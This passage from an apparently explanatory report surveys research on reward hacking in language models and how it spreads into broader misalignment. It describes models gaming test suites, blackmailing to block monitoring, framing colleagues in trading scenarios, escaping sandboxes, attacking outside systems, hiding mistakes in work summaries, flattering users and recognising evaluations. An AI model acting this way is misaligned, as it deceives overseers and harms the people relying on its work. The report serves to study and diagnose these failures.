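The result also depended on which tasks the researchers tested. After further training on human feedback, the model seemed aligned in conversation but not in programming tasks. Rogero (2026) likewise writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that the feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An auditor who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

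Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same link between hacking and misalignment in an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so that an honest solution would normally fail. The prompt hinted at the available exploits. Training lasted only 24 steps, with a batch size of 4. By the end, the runs that had learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt. Their misalignment rose as they learned to hack, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

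The misalignment score averages ten measurements. Eight are ratings from Petri, a tool that uses one language model to draw out bad behaviour from the model being tested and another to rate it. The other two are scenarios adapted from Anthropic's tests. In one, the model can use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it works as a trading assistant and can gain a larger role by fabricating a legal violation by a human colleague.

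### A reproduction with uneven results

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiment with models anyone can download. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competitive programming problems, filtered until Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The test suite could be gamed with the same three exploits as in Anthropic's experiment.

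When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty, even though the prompt also prohibited hacking. When about 70,000 synthetic documents replaced that description, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. The table shows how often some of the models that learned to hack gave a misaligned response on four tests. The first test uses general questions from Betley and colleagues, the second uses questions about the model's attitude to alignment, and the last two are versions of the blackmail and trading scenarios.

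| Model and source of knowledge | General questions | Alignment questions | Disrupts monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
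| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |

The trading scenario accounts for most of the misalignment in the Olmo models. In the first row, it contributes 65 of the 77 percentage points. Golechha and colleagues give this run an overall score of 12.8%, which is the sum of the four rates divided by six. They had dropped two of Anthropic's six tests as unsuitable for open models, so the score seems to count those two as zeros. The four tests in the table average 19%. Neither average is very informative when one scenario dominates.

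The two runs of Olmo 7B differed only in their random seed, yet one framed a colleague in 65% of attempts and the other in 39%. The rates on this test are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 attempts per run. With that many attempts, sampling error would rarely produce so large a gap, so the two models almost certainly differ in how often they frame a colleague. A team that trains one model and finds little misalignment should therefore be slow to conclude that its environments are harmless.

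Golechha and colleagues also repeated the training with the loopholes disabled. This comparison is needed to isolate the effect of hacking, because reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour even when there is nothing to exploit. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after learning to hack than after training without loopholes. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, despite its high scores, because the version trained without loopholes had also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

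Low scores don't necessarily mean that hacking has little effect. When Golechha and colleagues finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, as in the original study of emergent misalignment, its overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Its hacking runs scored around 6%. This model may be hard to push into broad misalignment, or the tests may be poor at detecting it.

### When cheating stayed close to the reward

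In the experiments so far, the researchers told the models about the exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov instead let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B find the loopholes by exploring during training in a varied collection of coding environments. They used no KL penalty, and they changed the mix of environments during training to encourage exploration.

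The models learned many different exploits. In one environment, Yudelson and Ivanov had the problems run their tests in different ways so that no single trick would work on all of them. Both models still found one that did, which was to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS's reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat, while Kimi's never did, even when Kimi took several steps to get around a restriction.

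Hacking carried over to new tasks, but unevenly. The trained models hacked more than the originals on several tests not used in training, including one where a model can cheat against a chess program. In a new environment about speeding up calculations, GPT-OSS became steadily more inclined to cheat as training went on, and it found exploits that the researchers hadn't expected. In a maze task, however, the model rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, which would have shown that the function was easy to game. When it did look, it exploited the flaw.

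The models tended to try the first exploit they generated and then stop. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had taught the models a set of exploits and a slight tendency to use them, but little tendency to search for new ones.

They found almost no broader misalignment. Both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. Only about 1% of answers to the general questions from Betley and colleagues were misaligned. Tests with Petri showed no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training.

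Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that described cheating as a clear sign of a misaligned model and strictly forbade it. The hack rate fell briefly and recovered, but the misalignment scores hardly moved. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, strict warnings produced far more misalignment than prompts that permitted hacking, The Decoder reports. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Yudelson and Ivanov introduced their prompt after the model had already learned to hack. No mention of the prompt appeared in the model's reasoning, so it may have ignored the warning rather than learned to defy it.

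In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger experiment. They trained an Opus-class model, similar in size to one of Anthropic's leading commercial models, on 80 production environments. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, these were real training environments where Anthropic had found reward hacking or judged it possible. A review had found faults, including broken tasks and wrong settings, in more than 10% of the environments in use. The experiment therefore used realistic tasks, but with an unrealistically high share of environments known or suspected to allow reward hacking.

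The model took severe actions when they could raise its score. In simulations, it broke out of its isolated environment, attacked outside systems that its instructions had ruled out, altered its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. It sometimes did so after describing the systems as real. The checkpoint that training started from never made such attacks. ITmedia adds that Anthropic's released models didn't behave similarly either. Those models also went through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning in general is unlikely to explain the behavior.

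Without an apparent grader, the same model looked aligned. It refused to help with serious harm or to escape from its developers' control. But according to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic could get the model to do such things by telling it that a grader would score the task and making the grader clearly visible. Since the model and the request stayed the same, this is good evidence that the prospect of reward was driving the behaviour. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode.

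Clean results on an alignment test need careful interpretation, because the model may expect a grader to score that test too. It could pass because it behaves well even when nobody is scoring it, or because it correctly guesses what the test rewards.

### The experiments side by side

The table compares the reinforcement learning experiments. A dash means that no value is given here.

| Experiment | Model | How it learned of the exploits | Variety of tasks | KL penalty | What spread | What did not |
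|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or prompt | Production coding tasks, three exploits | – | Lying, sabotage, framing colleagues | Misalignment in chat, after training on human feedback |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents, prompt or both | Programming contests, three exploits | 0 to 0.1 with prompts, 0 with documents alone | Framing colleagues, some disruption of monitoring | Misalignment on most general questions |
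| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, sometimes after documents | 103 coding problems, few exploits | – | Misalignment on most tests | No clear exception |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Exploration | Many coding environments and exploits | None | Hacking on some new tasks | Broad misalignment, persistent search for exploits |
| Qi and colleagues | Opus-class Claude | During training | 80 production environments | – | Severe actions in pursuit of reward | Misalignment without an apparent grader |

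The rates in these studies aren't directly comparable, partly because they come from different misalignment graders. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original graders, which suited Claude, marked garbled or evasive answers from smaller models as misaligned. They replaced those graders with a single strict one that flags only clear ill intent. A model could get a lower misalignment score under the new grader without behaving any better.

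### Did the documents cause the misalignment?

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that describing exploits to a model beforehand may make misalignment more likely. A model given descriptions of "reward hacking" may represent it as a single trait associated with a malicious character. Learning to hack would then also instill the rest of that character. A model that finds exploits by trial and error might learn them only as useful techniques.

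The documents a model is trained on can influence what it learns from reward hacking. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents stating that reward hackers favour consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. Llama became significantly more consequentialist after it was trained on these documents and learned to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone.

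They also tried to break the link between hacking and misalignment by using about 56,000 documents that described hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model endorsed hacking, even under hostile questioning, but learning to hack then made it more misaligned than before. The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine.

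Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more likely to disrupt monitoring. Leaving out that test raised the probability only to 1.6%. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to weaken.

Training on documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, also raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, though not in the two smaller models that Golechha and colleagues tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such rise. But Jose and Stastny say that, for one set of documents linking hacking with misalignment, avoiding the rise required a mixture in which only 1% of documents described hacking. Experiments that use such documents should therefore test the model before and after reinforcement learning.

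But the documents can't be necessary for misalignment, because MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny all found some when only the prompt described the exploits. A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, since a prompt also introduces hacking as something the model could recognise as wrong. To test it, someone would have to train the same model in the same environments with and without a description of the exploits, then compare the two versions' misalignment once they hacked equally often.

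### The model's prior character

Some models may be harder to make broadly misaligned than others. GPT-OSS 120B is the best candidate, because it appears in two of the studies and did not become broadly misaligned in either. In one set of runs, Golechha and colleagues accidentally gave it both the documents and the description in the prompt. It learned to hack, but its overall misalignment score fell.

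Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that this is the main explanation, since both GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 became misaligned when finetuned on insecure code. But finetuning makes a model imitate someone else's answers, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives. A model with a settled character might therefore resist reinforcement learning better than finetuning.

Earlier safety training doesn't explain the pattern by itself. GPT-OSS had been through OpenAI's full training before these experiments, while Olmo had not had comparable training in the runs with documents. But the Llama model that became broadly misaligned was also a finished assistant.

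Golechha and colleagues think emergent misalignment may depend on a model's sense of itself, because a model that connects its bad actions with its own character can take on a bad character. Many open models have trouble naming themselves, which might explain the weak results for Olmo. On this account, a large Claude model should show the strongest change of character, but the Opus-class model showed the least. By then, Anthropic's ordinary training had begun to include prompts that permit hacking, which may have weakened the association between hacking and bad character. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, the two Claude experiments are less comparable than they appear.

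### Variety and amount of training

Golechha and colleagues expect a greater variety of tasks to produce more misalignment, because a model can memorise three exploits but needs something more general to handle many. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility. A model that learns a few tricks that always work may come to see itself as a cheat, while a wide range of tricks may just teach it many techniques.

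The published results on changes of character fit the second prediction better. Broad misalignment appeared in experiments with a few exploits, but not in the two with the most varied tasks. The first prediction may still be right about reward-seeking. The growth rule for competing behaviours implies that more kinds of task favour a general pursuit of reward over separate habits, and the Opus-class model, trained on 80 environments, pursued reward most forcefully. Variety might therefore encourage reward-seeking and discourage a change of character. This is only a hypothesis, because there are just five experiments and they also differ in model and scale.

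Kimi and GPT-OSS fit it only partly, because their training was varied but they pursued reward only weakly. Nearly all their training tasks involved software, and they hacked much less often on other kinds of task, so their training may have been less varied than the number of environments suggests.

The training of Kimi and GPT-OSS may also have been too short. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good settings for Kimi and discarded the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had started producing random tokens. More training might have made both models look for exploits more persistently.

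It's less likely that more training would have changed their character. Llama became broadly misaligned within 24 steps. In the runs with documents, its misalignment stayed flat once nearly every rollout hacked. This is expected with GRPO, because the model learns almost nothing from a group whose rollouts all succeed. A long run at a 100% hack rate can therefore contain little more effective training in hacking than a short one.

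The KL penalty may also affect how far gaming spreads. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo models trained with a penalty of 0.02 hacked while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, the models reasoned openly about hacking and showed more misalignment. In a wider set of runs with one style of hint, the overall misalignment score was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with a penalty of 0.1. They say they haven't repeated the main comparison with enough random seeds. Removing the penalty isn't enough to cause misalignment, since Yudelson and Ivanov used none.

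### What a clean result rules out

A test that finds no misalignment may have been too small to catch rare misbehaviour, or it may have been run in the wrong setting, as the difference between chat and programming results in Anthropic's first experiment shows. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when the context contains particular triggers. It would therefore make sense to repeat the character questions for a model trained on coding tasks in the middle of such a task, with prompts like those used in training.

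Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Golechha and colleagues added various sentences to the prompt of a misaligned Olmo model. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. The differences were small and they tried this on only two models, so the finding justifies only some caution when a test finds no misalignment.

Publication bias, by contrast, can make broad misalignment look like a more common result of learning to hack than it is. Researchers have mentioned several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack, some of them made before Anthropic's first study. Nobody has counted these attempts. If three groups published positive results while six others abandoned negative ones, readers would see three successes in three attempts when the real rate was one in three.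 The published studies show that learning to hack can lead to broad misalignment, but not how often.

### Three grades of drift

The experiments suggest three outcomes, which differ in how much of the model's behaviour has changed.

In the mildest grade, the model has learned a set of tricks. It games tasks that resemble those in training, and sometimes adapts a trick to a new task, but no single goal predicts what it does elsewhere. Most of what Yudelson and Ivanov saw fits this description. So does EleutherAI's experiment with different kinds of exploit, where finetuning mainly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. EleutherAI saw a few exceptions, including one kind of exploit that two models could find only after finetuning. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking highly generalisable, and Khalifa and colleagues found that it carried over to unseen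 domains. Both claims are compatible with this grade, because a model can cheat on new tasks without behaving differently when it has nothing to gain from cheating.

In the second grade, the model pursues reward within an episode. It tends to do whatever earns a high score on the current task whenever it can tell what that is, including on tasks unlike those in training. The Opus-class model is the clearest example. OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason, without special prompting, about what their graders will reward, though reasoning about a grader is weaker evidence than changing behaviour to suit it.

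The third grade is a broad change of character, where the model behaves harmfully even when no grader would reward it. The models studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny come closest to this. A model changed in this way might lie, help criminals and sabotage research without having a single new goal that explains all three.

An auditor can separate the grades by varying the task and the presence of a grader independently.

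| Test | Set of tricks | Pursuit of reward | Change of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a known exploit | Games it | Games it | Games it |
| Unfamiliar graded task with a new exploit | Seldom games it | Games it | Varies |
| Harmful request, no apparent grader | Refuses | Refuses | Sometimes complies |
| Same request, with a grader that rewards compliance | Refuses | Complies | Sometimes complies |

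Real models don't always fit a single column. The Olmo model that framed a colleague in 65% of attempts gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the general questions, so its character had changed in some situations and hardly at all in others. GPT-OSS 120B falls between the first two grades. It rarely searched for new exploits, but a hacking-trained version of the same model had a large grader gap. The two results are compatible if the model follows the grader's preferences when it has information about them but does little to find that information. Yudelson and Ivanov saw this pattern in a number-guessing task, where both their models took the best-rewarded action once they found it but seldom explored enough to find it.

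These grades measure how widely behaviour has changed, not how dangerous it is. The most serious actions in these experiments came from a model at the second grade. There is also no evidence that models pass through the grades in order. Llama reached the third within a few steps, while the Opus-class model was still at the second after far more training.

Astral Codex Ten finds it somewhat reassuring that the Opus-class model misbehaved only on graded tasks. It describes the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist's theory that simple reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, but long plans to obtain a score do not, because ordinary use has no score. The theory is based on everyday experience with current models, not an experiment.

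Even if a model learns to game only graded tasks, it may mistake ordinary tasks for graded ones. A company that asks a coding assistant to make its tests pass puts the model in nearly the same situation as in training, and the model can tell the two apart only from the prompt and its surroundings.

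## Tracing a failure back to training

A coding assistant that cheats in ordinary use may have learned to do so during reinforcement learning, but there are other explanations. It may have been following instructions to make the tests pass by any means. It may have learned the behaviour from its pre-training data, the large body of text it was trained on first. Or the test used to detect the cheating may have been faulty, for instance because the task had no honest solution.

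Several of these explanations can be true together. Suppose an investigator runs an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model from two points in training) with two sets of instructions and finds these invented rates of cheating:

| Checkpoint | Plain instructions | "Pass at any cost" |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 3% |
| Late | 2% | 40% |

Under the demanding instructions, the late checkpoint cheats 13 times as often as the early one and 20 times as often as it does under the plain instructions. An investigator who varied only the checkpoint or only the instructions would attribute the cheating entirely to that factor. Rewording the instructions would nearly stop the cheating, but it would return as soon as a user wrote similarly demanding ones.

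### The same test on earlier checkpoints

The most direct way to find out whether training contributed to a failure is to repeat the test on earlier checkpoints with the same instructions, tools and grader. If the failure rate rises during reinforcement learning, something in that training contributed. If the rate was just as high before reinforcement learning began, the more likely cause is the earlier training data, the instructions or the test.

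An early checkpoint may also look honest because it isn't capable enough to cheat. The investigator should count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, and give each checkpoint a hint about the exploit. If the early checkpoint understands the hint and still does the task honestly, lack of ability is a less likely explanation for its honesty.

Rare failures are harder to compare, because a few hundred attempts may contain none. EleutherAI describes a way to estimate their probability by writing the first part of the model's reasoning for it. The tester supplies an opening that leads towards an exploit, lets the model continue, and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself:

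P(exploit) = E[ P(z | x) / q(z | x) · r(x, z) ]

Here x is the task, z is an opening drawn from the tester's distribution q, P(z | x) is the probability that the model would write that opening unaided, and r(x, z) is the share of continuations that end in an exploit. Suppose a model would write an opening once in 100,000 attempts and then cheat in 30% of those cases. That opening contributes 3 in a million to the total, so a million ordinary samples would contain about three such exploits. The estimate will be too low if the tester's openings leave out some of the ways the model starts to cheat. EleutherAI set out to test how accurate such estimates are when hacking is very rare, and whether changes in them predict later hacking.

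Even if a model doesn't show the failure at the start of reinforcement learning, the earlier training data may still have caused it, as experiments by Khalifa and colleagues showed. To check, an investigator has to repeat the whole training process without the suspect examples.

Seeing a failure during training doesn't prove that training caused it, either. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, one of which took place in training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries of its work to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. Because this happened in training, a customer's instructions can't have caused it. Showing that training had encouraged the behaviour would require evidence that it became more common from one checkpoint to the next and that the altered summaries led to higher rewards. OpenAI cautions that its reports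 describe individual cases and don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

### From a suspected change to a rerun

Testing a series of checkpoints also shows roughly when a failure appeared. The investigator can compare that date with a log of changes to the reward, the graders and the mix of tasks. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants independent investigators to ask after serious incidents whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

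A change in the reward shortly before the failure appeared is a good lead, but teams often change several things at once. To test whether the reward change caused the failure, they can go back to the last checkpoint without the failure and train some copies with the change and some without it. This comparison gives the strongest evidence about which part of training was responsible, though it takes much more compute than testing saved checkpoints.

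One run with the change and one without aren't enough, because the onset of gaming varies a lot between random seeds. Suppose a team trains four copies with the change and four without, and the failure appears in exactly the four with it. If the change made no difference, the probability of that split would be 1 in 70. With two copies of each kind, it would be 1 in 6.

Correcting the reward of a model that already hacks, as Beigi and colleagues did, can show that the flawed reward was sustaining the behaviour. To find out what started it, researchers have to begin the rerun before the behaviour appears.

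### The system's own account

A model's written reasoning can help an investigator work out what the model was trying to do and rule out a simple misunderstanding. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users didn't want this. Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough to stop them. The models also disavowed cheating when asked, so their answers were a poor guide to what they did.

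Stated reasoning is much weaker evidence about training. A model has no record of the updates that shaped it, so its explanation of where a habit came from is a guess. Its reasoning may also leave out the habit, as happened with most of the hacks that Yan and Hewitt studied. An explicit mention of the grader is still useful because it suggests which rewards and checkpoints to examine first.

### The GPT-4o update

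In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI named one specific change to the reward, an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

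OpenAI was fairly cautious about this explanation, calling it an "early assessment". It said that each change "may have" contributed and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was more general and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Returning to the previous version gave users more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. But the rollback undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't show whether the thumbs signal was the cause. OpenAI doesn't describe rerunning the training without that signal.

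Even a rerun could mislead if the changes mattered only in combination, as OpenAI suspected. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, and two new signals each add 0.2. With one new signal, the answer still has a net penalty of 0.1 points, but with both it has a net bonus of 0.1. A team that tested each new signal separately would find no problem, and removing either one from the final version would seem to fix it. With three suspected changes, the team would need to test all eight combinations.

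Before the rollback, OpenAI mitigated much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A prompt can suppress behaviour that came from training, so this improvement doesn't show that the old prompt had caused the sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so there were no scores to show when the change happened. Its general evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so it partly shared the weakness of the new reward signal, since users who liked being flattered would have made both look better.

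There is strong evidence that the update caused the problem, and moderate evidence that the new reward signal was an important part of the cause. We can't tell from this evidence whether GPT-4o had acquired a general goal of pleasing users or only a more flattering style.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from these shares which model was more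 prone to join, because the shares also depend on how many copies of each were running.

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the benchmark's scorer worked, and not at stealing answers. Its investigators had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels could overlap:

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
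| A solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The primary motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The labelling agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR found that they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records they were reading. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but METR also supported its conclusion with the agents' messages and many examples of their reasoning.

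The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is more informative than the labels. They had already found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to check their records and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so those answers would have earned full marks. The agents put enormous effort into defeating a nonexistent check, which is what we would expect from reward-seeking. Without a comparison group that expected no check, though, we can't measure how much this belief mattered.

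Some behaviour is harder to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help the others. Many thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Another agent cancelled its experiment because the experiment might have spoiled its own result. The agents seem to have wanted both to pass their own tasks and to help the group pass.

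None of this shows where those aims came from. METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but METR's findings are relevant to each possible source.

Each agent's original instructions were to use one specified vulnerability, with a warning that other approaches would fail. They didn't include attacking Hugging Face, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that doing so was out of scope. But once the agents reached the message board, they received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as new instructions.

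The test setup clearly contributed. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR thinks being given an impossible task drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents also had large budgets and a shared system through which they could find one another. Comparing how often agents with possible and impossible tasks joined the attack would help show how much the impossible tasks mattered.

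Some evidence suggests that training contributed too. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their willingness to help. Gaming during training is another plausible cause, given the simulated attacks by the Opus-class model in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. That experiment shows what such training can do, but it involved a different company's model, so it doesn't show what happened at OpenAI.

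Even one belief can be hard to trace back to training. In METR's example, the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may have known that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, learned from reinforcement learning that scorers ignore it, or picked up the idea from the benchmark paper or other background knowledge. Testing earlier checkpoints could help separate these explanations, particularly if investigators tested each checkpoint with and without the paper.

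Such tests need access to the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, and it told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevents the most useful comparisons. A developer could instead keep the relevant checkpoints under strict controls and run them only in sealed simulations.

### When cheating changes the measurement

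Investigators also have to decide how to score an attempt that cheats. METR (2026) had to decide this in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

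| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives an estimate well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

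The choice of how to count cheating can also reverse a comparison between checkpoints. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 50% of its tasks honestly and fails the rest, while a later one solves 40% honestly, cheats on 30% and fails 30%. The score falls from 50% to 40% if cheating counts as failure, but rises to 57% if the investigator discards those attempts and to 70% if cheating counts as success. It is better to report honest successes, cheating and ordinary failures separately for every checkpoint.

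METR adds that the prompts in its test software and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Its cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a result for that model in that test. Attributing the rate to training would require comparing checkpoints using the same prompts and task wording.

### Why gaming rates don't measure goals

By late 2026, there was also an independent comparison of gaming across models, from the AI safety company Gray Swan. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, the rates across 25 scenarios included these:

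| Model | Developer | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of its newer benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. The differences between the models' results are large enough to matter to someone choosing a model for similar tasks. But we can't tell from the results what caused those differences, because the models differ in pre-training data, reinforcement learning and much else.

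An average rate also doesn't show how gaming is distributed across scenarios. A model has a 4% rate if it always cheats in one of 25 equally weighted scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheats in 4% of its attempts at every scenario. The first model may have learned a single trick, while the second may have a weak but general tendency to cheat. Results for each scenario would help distinguish them, but testing for a goal would still require changing what the model believes about the grader.

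A low rate may also reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Its 0.8% may be accurate, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. METR raised a similar concern after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was overt enough to detect, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

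## Choosing a countermeasure

Which remedy works depends on what caused the problem. Reducing exploration noise may help with a robot that learned to take a detour under heavy noise, but it won't close a loophole in a test suite. A team that knows whether its problem comes from noise, a loophole, fast amplification or spread to other tasks can rule out most of the remedies below.

### Reducing the noise

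A trainer setting a noise schedule needs to know how low the noise must go and how much training should remain after that. In cliff walking, the edge route is better only when fewer than about 0.75% of moves are random. If the trainer starts at 10% and lowers the rate linearly to zero at the end of the run, the noise is below that level for only the last 7.5% of training. If the rate reaches zero halfway through, the agent has 54% of the run to learn the edge route.

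Similar reasoning gives a final weight for an entropy bonus. Suppose the best action is worth g more than each of n alternatives, and the trainer wants the policy to choose it with probability p. The formula for the optimal policy then requires a weight of at most

T = g / log( n · p / (1 − p) )

If there are twenty alternatives, each worth 0.2 less than the best action, and the target is 95%, the final weight should be at most about 0.034.

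Even with a good schedule, the policy may keep a solution it found under heavy noise. To check for this, a team can train a second copy with low noise from the start and compare the two with the noise switched off. If the second copy does better, the schedule hasn't undone the distortion.

Off-policy learning is an alternative when the noise has to stay high during training, since Q-learning can learn the route along the cliff edge even while its agent keeps falling off. It is a poor choice when the disturbance continues after training, as it did for the agent that drank the whisky. A policy that scores well without noise but badly under realistic disturbances is a warning sign of this problem.

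The usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models train on the model's own samples, so off-policy learning is seldom a simple substitute. An easier countermeasure is to evaluate the model at the temperature and on the hardware that will be used in deployment, which takes only some extra computation. The evaluation should measure specification gaming as well as task scores, because the model that Khalifa and colleagues trained cheated more consistently once they removed the sampling noise.

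### Closing loopholes and choosing tasks

Repairing the environment removes the reward for an exploit without relying on a detector. After Jose and Stastny patched all the known loopholes in their programming environment, models trained in it showed much less misalignment than those that had learned to hack. Repairs can be simple. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that agents could cheat on all four of its agent benchmarks, either by searching the web for solutions or by using old versions of the code left in the task files. The developers removed the leaked history, then checked for remaining cheats with an AI judge and manual review, and found no significant cheating.

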